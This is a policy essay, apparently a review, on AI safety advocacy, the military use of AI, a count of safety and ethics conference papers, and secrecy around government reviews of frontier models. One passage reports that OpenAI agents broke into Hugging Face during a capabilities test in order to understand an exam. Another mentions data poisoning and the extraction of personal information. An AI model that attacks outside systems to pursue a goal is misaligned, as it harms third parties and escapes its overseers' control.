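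Khlaaf and Myers West also care about who chooses the threshold. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. AI companies that set their own limits on catastrophic risk are doing both. Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One adds up the total damage to society, and the other gives extra weight to concentrated suffering, so that disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He believed that autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the first, while democracies use both.

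### How an arms race could weaken the army

If officials treat AI adoption as proof of national strength, they have a reason to accept broad test scores instead of slow trials of each military use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West want the same for military AI.

Without such trials, commercial models could bring their weaknesses into military networks. An enemy could plant false data in the public material developers use for training, or extract personal information from a model and use it to find targets. Errors also build up when one AI system relies on another's output. If three systems transcribe a call, translate it and identify the speaker, and each is independently right 90% of the time, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

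Khlaaf and Myers West say this is already happening. They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to translate Arabic, which the models handle poorly, and estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. In the United States, a Pentagon task force on generative AI ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation, even though the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. Military and civilian standards influence each other, so lower military standards could spread to the police or the power grid. Khlaaf said in a statement from the AI Now Institute that the push was placing "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

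This is a good argument about military deployment, and defence analysts who want reliable AI should find it easy to accept. It describes AI safety advocates less well. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Drexel among those who promote the race, but a month earlier the Future of Life Institute had asked for a moratorium on the riskiest systems.

In April 2025 they also called fears about AI autonomy speculative, a claim that became harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face. Their methods work best when engineers can list the hazards in advance, and OpenAI had not expected its agents to attack another company to understand an exam. But the break-in happened during a capabilities test, and a safety engineer would have asked beforehand what else the test could damage.

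Khlaaf and Myers West also give a slightly flattering history of nuclear power. Until Congress split it up in 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The regulator that replaced it adopted safety goals only in 1986, decades after the first commercial reactors opened. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on thresholds for AI could take years or decades, but they don't say what officials should do about new models in the meantime.

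### A count of 69,290 papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) has the best numbers on omitted harms. It examined papers accepted by ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, then reread the likely candidates and confirmed 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

Safety and ethics papers cover very different topics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time (1,282 to 1,213).

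| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Six of the eight safety papers mention race only in passing. The 11.3% figure needs careful interpretation, because a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" did not count as mentioning harm to people.

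A second language model's labels matched the first's on 85% of sampled papers for harm to people and on 96% for a focus on race. One of the study's authors reviewed 131 mismatches and preferred the first model's label in 73% of them. The labels are reasonably reliable, but they depend on the definition of safety. Silva uses a narrow one, covering misuse, misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper about a chatbot's racial bias would usually count as ethics, which partly explains why race is nearly absent from safety papers.

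Silva acknowledges this and tries to avoid the problem by examining how authors themselves described racial harm. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the language of safety. Even researchers who found that toxicity filters treated speakers of African American English unfairly presented this as an ethics problem. This is better evidence of a divide between the fields because it doesn't depend on how the model sorted the papers.

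Silva, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, explains the counts by arguing that the safety field's idea of humanity leaves Black people out. An ordinary division of labour between specialists could also explain them, and the counts can't show which explanation is right.

The conference papers are even weaker evidence about advocacy. Only one paper in the sample is mainly about biological risk, although biological weapons were the danger that advocates and officials agreed on most. A subject can therefore be almost absent from these conferences and still dominate a campaign in Washington. The timing also counts against blaming the national security argument. Safety's share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, and conferences had accepted nearly all of the 2024 papers before the November election. Race-focused ethics papers also increased, from 17 to 69 a year, or from about 0.24% to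 0.34% of all papers.

The study is more useful as a guide to the expertise officials can call on. If a senator asked safety researchers how to test a frontier model for discrimination, few would have done it before. Most developers' safety frameworks don't cover discrimination either, though Silva names NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. To learn which harms advocates dropped, someone would have to count their submissions, testimony and meetings before and after the election.

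### Secrecy and the reviewers

Treating AI as a security matter also changes who gets to examine it. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify for review. The agency knows more about hacking than any civilian body, but it breaks into foreign computers and could use the flaws a model finds to do so. It once kept a Microsoft Windows flaw secret for years, and the NotPetya attack later spread partly through that flaw. Civil liberties groups also remember that the agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk.

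Outsiders have struggled to find out how the review works. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the rules in August and then sued. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

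In September the two sides reached an agreement about the remaining documents, but the administration then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 60 pages it withheld, including the seven-page framework itself. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

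Some secrecy makes sense, because if the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to pass it and criminals might learn from it. There is less reason to keep the public from knowing the legal basis for the review or the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. If nobody outside the government can check these, an administration could favour companies it likes and delay the others.

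Civilian testing has also become less open. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI's successor, CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). La Nación's fuller version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, adds that CAISSI had no permanent leader. One director lasted days and the next a few months. CAISSI still issues guidance, such as its draft on measuring uplift, but in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing safety results for particular AI systems. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more money.

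The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in an institution, without evidence they can verify. At present, the public also has to trust the reviewers largely without such evidence.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over its closed meetings, and a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records but has not yet ruled on whether the panel is legal. Safety advocates didn't create the panel, but it shows how a national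 security purpose can give companies influence over policy while excluding the public.

Security arguments can even encourage discrimination. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies. Her concern has some basis. In October prosecutors accused a Saudi engineer of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, and in January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. But citizenship is a poor way to identify spies, and American laboratories depend on researchers from abroad. Companies could instead limit and monitor everyone's access to sensitive material, which would also catch disloyal Americans.

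### Did anyone else take up these harms?

Advocates kept some of these concerns on their lists of policy requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for laws against deepfake pornography, and the Future of Life Institute paid more attention to jobs in 2025 than in 2024. These efforts achieved little beyond an unfunded research hub on jobs in the AI Action Plan.

A better reply is that other people were already dealing with these harms. The FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, had a budget of about $425 million in 2024, while CAISI gets $10 million a year. Most of the FTC's money goes to mergers, ordinary scams and other matters unrelated to AI, so it may still give AI too little attention. But the difference in funding is some reason to think a small safety group could reasonably concentrate on dangers that no large agency is dedicated to.

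State laws partly support this reply. Congress has let states keep their laws on children, discrimination and deepfakes, but the Justice Department has taken part in the suit against Colorado's discrimination law, which shows how vulnerable such laws are when the federal government opposes them. Such laws also need enforcement. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but when state auditors checked 32 companies, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

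Advocates can argue that a narrow coalition gets more done. Rules on DNA screening and chip exports are binding, and a campaign that also demanded action on policing and jobs might have lost the Republicans who supported those rules. But after nearly two years of security arguments, CAISI, which tests AI models, receives about one-eighth as much funding as its British counterpart. Britain's institute also dropped work on bias, so a narrower focus can't explain the difference.

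The Take It Down Act fits this reply less well. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is narrow, but its supporters won binding duties for private companies by talking about teenage girls and their classmates, without having to invoke a threat to the state.
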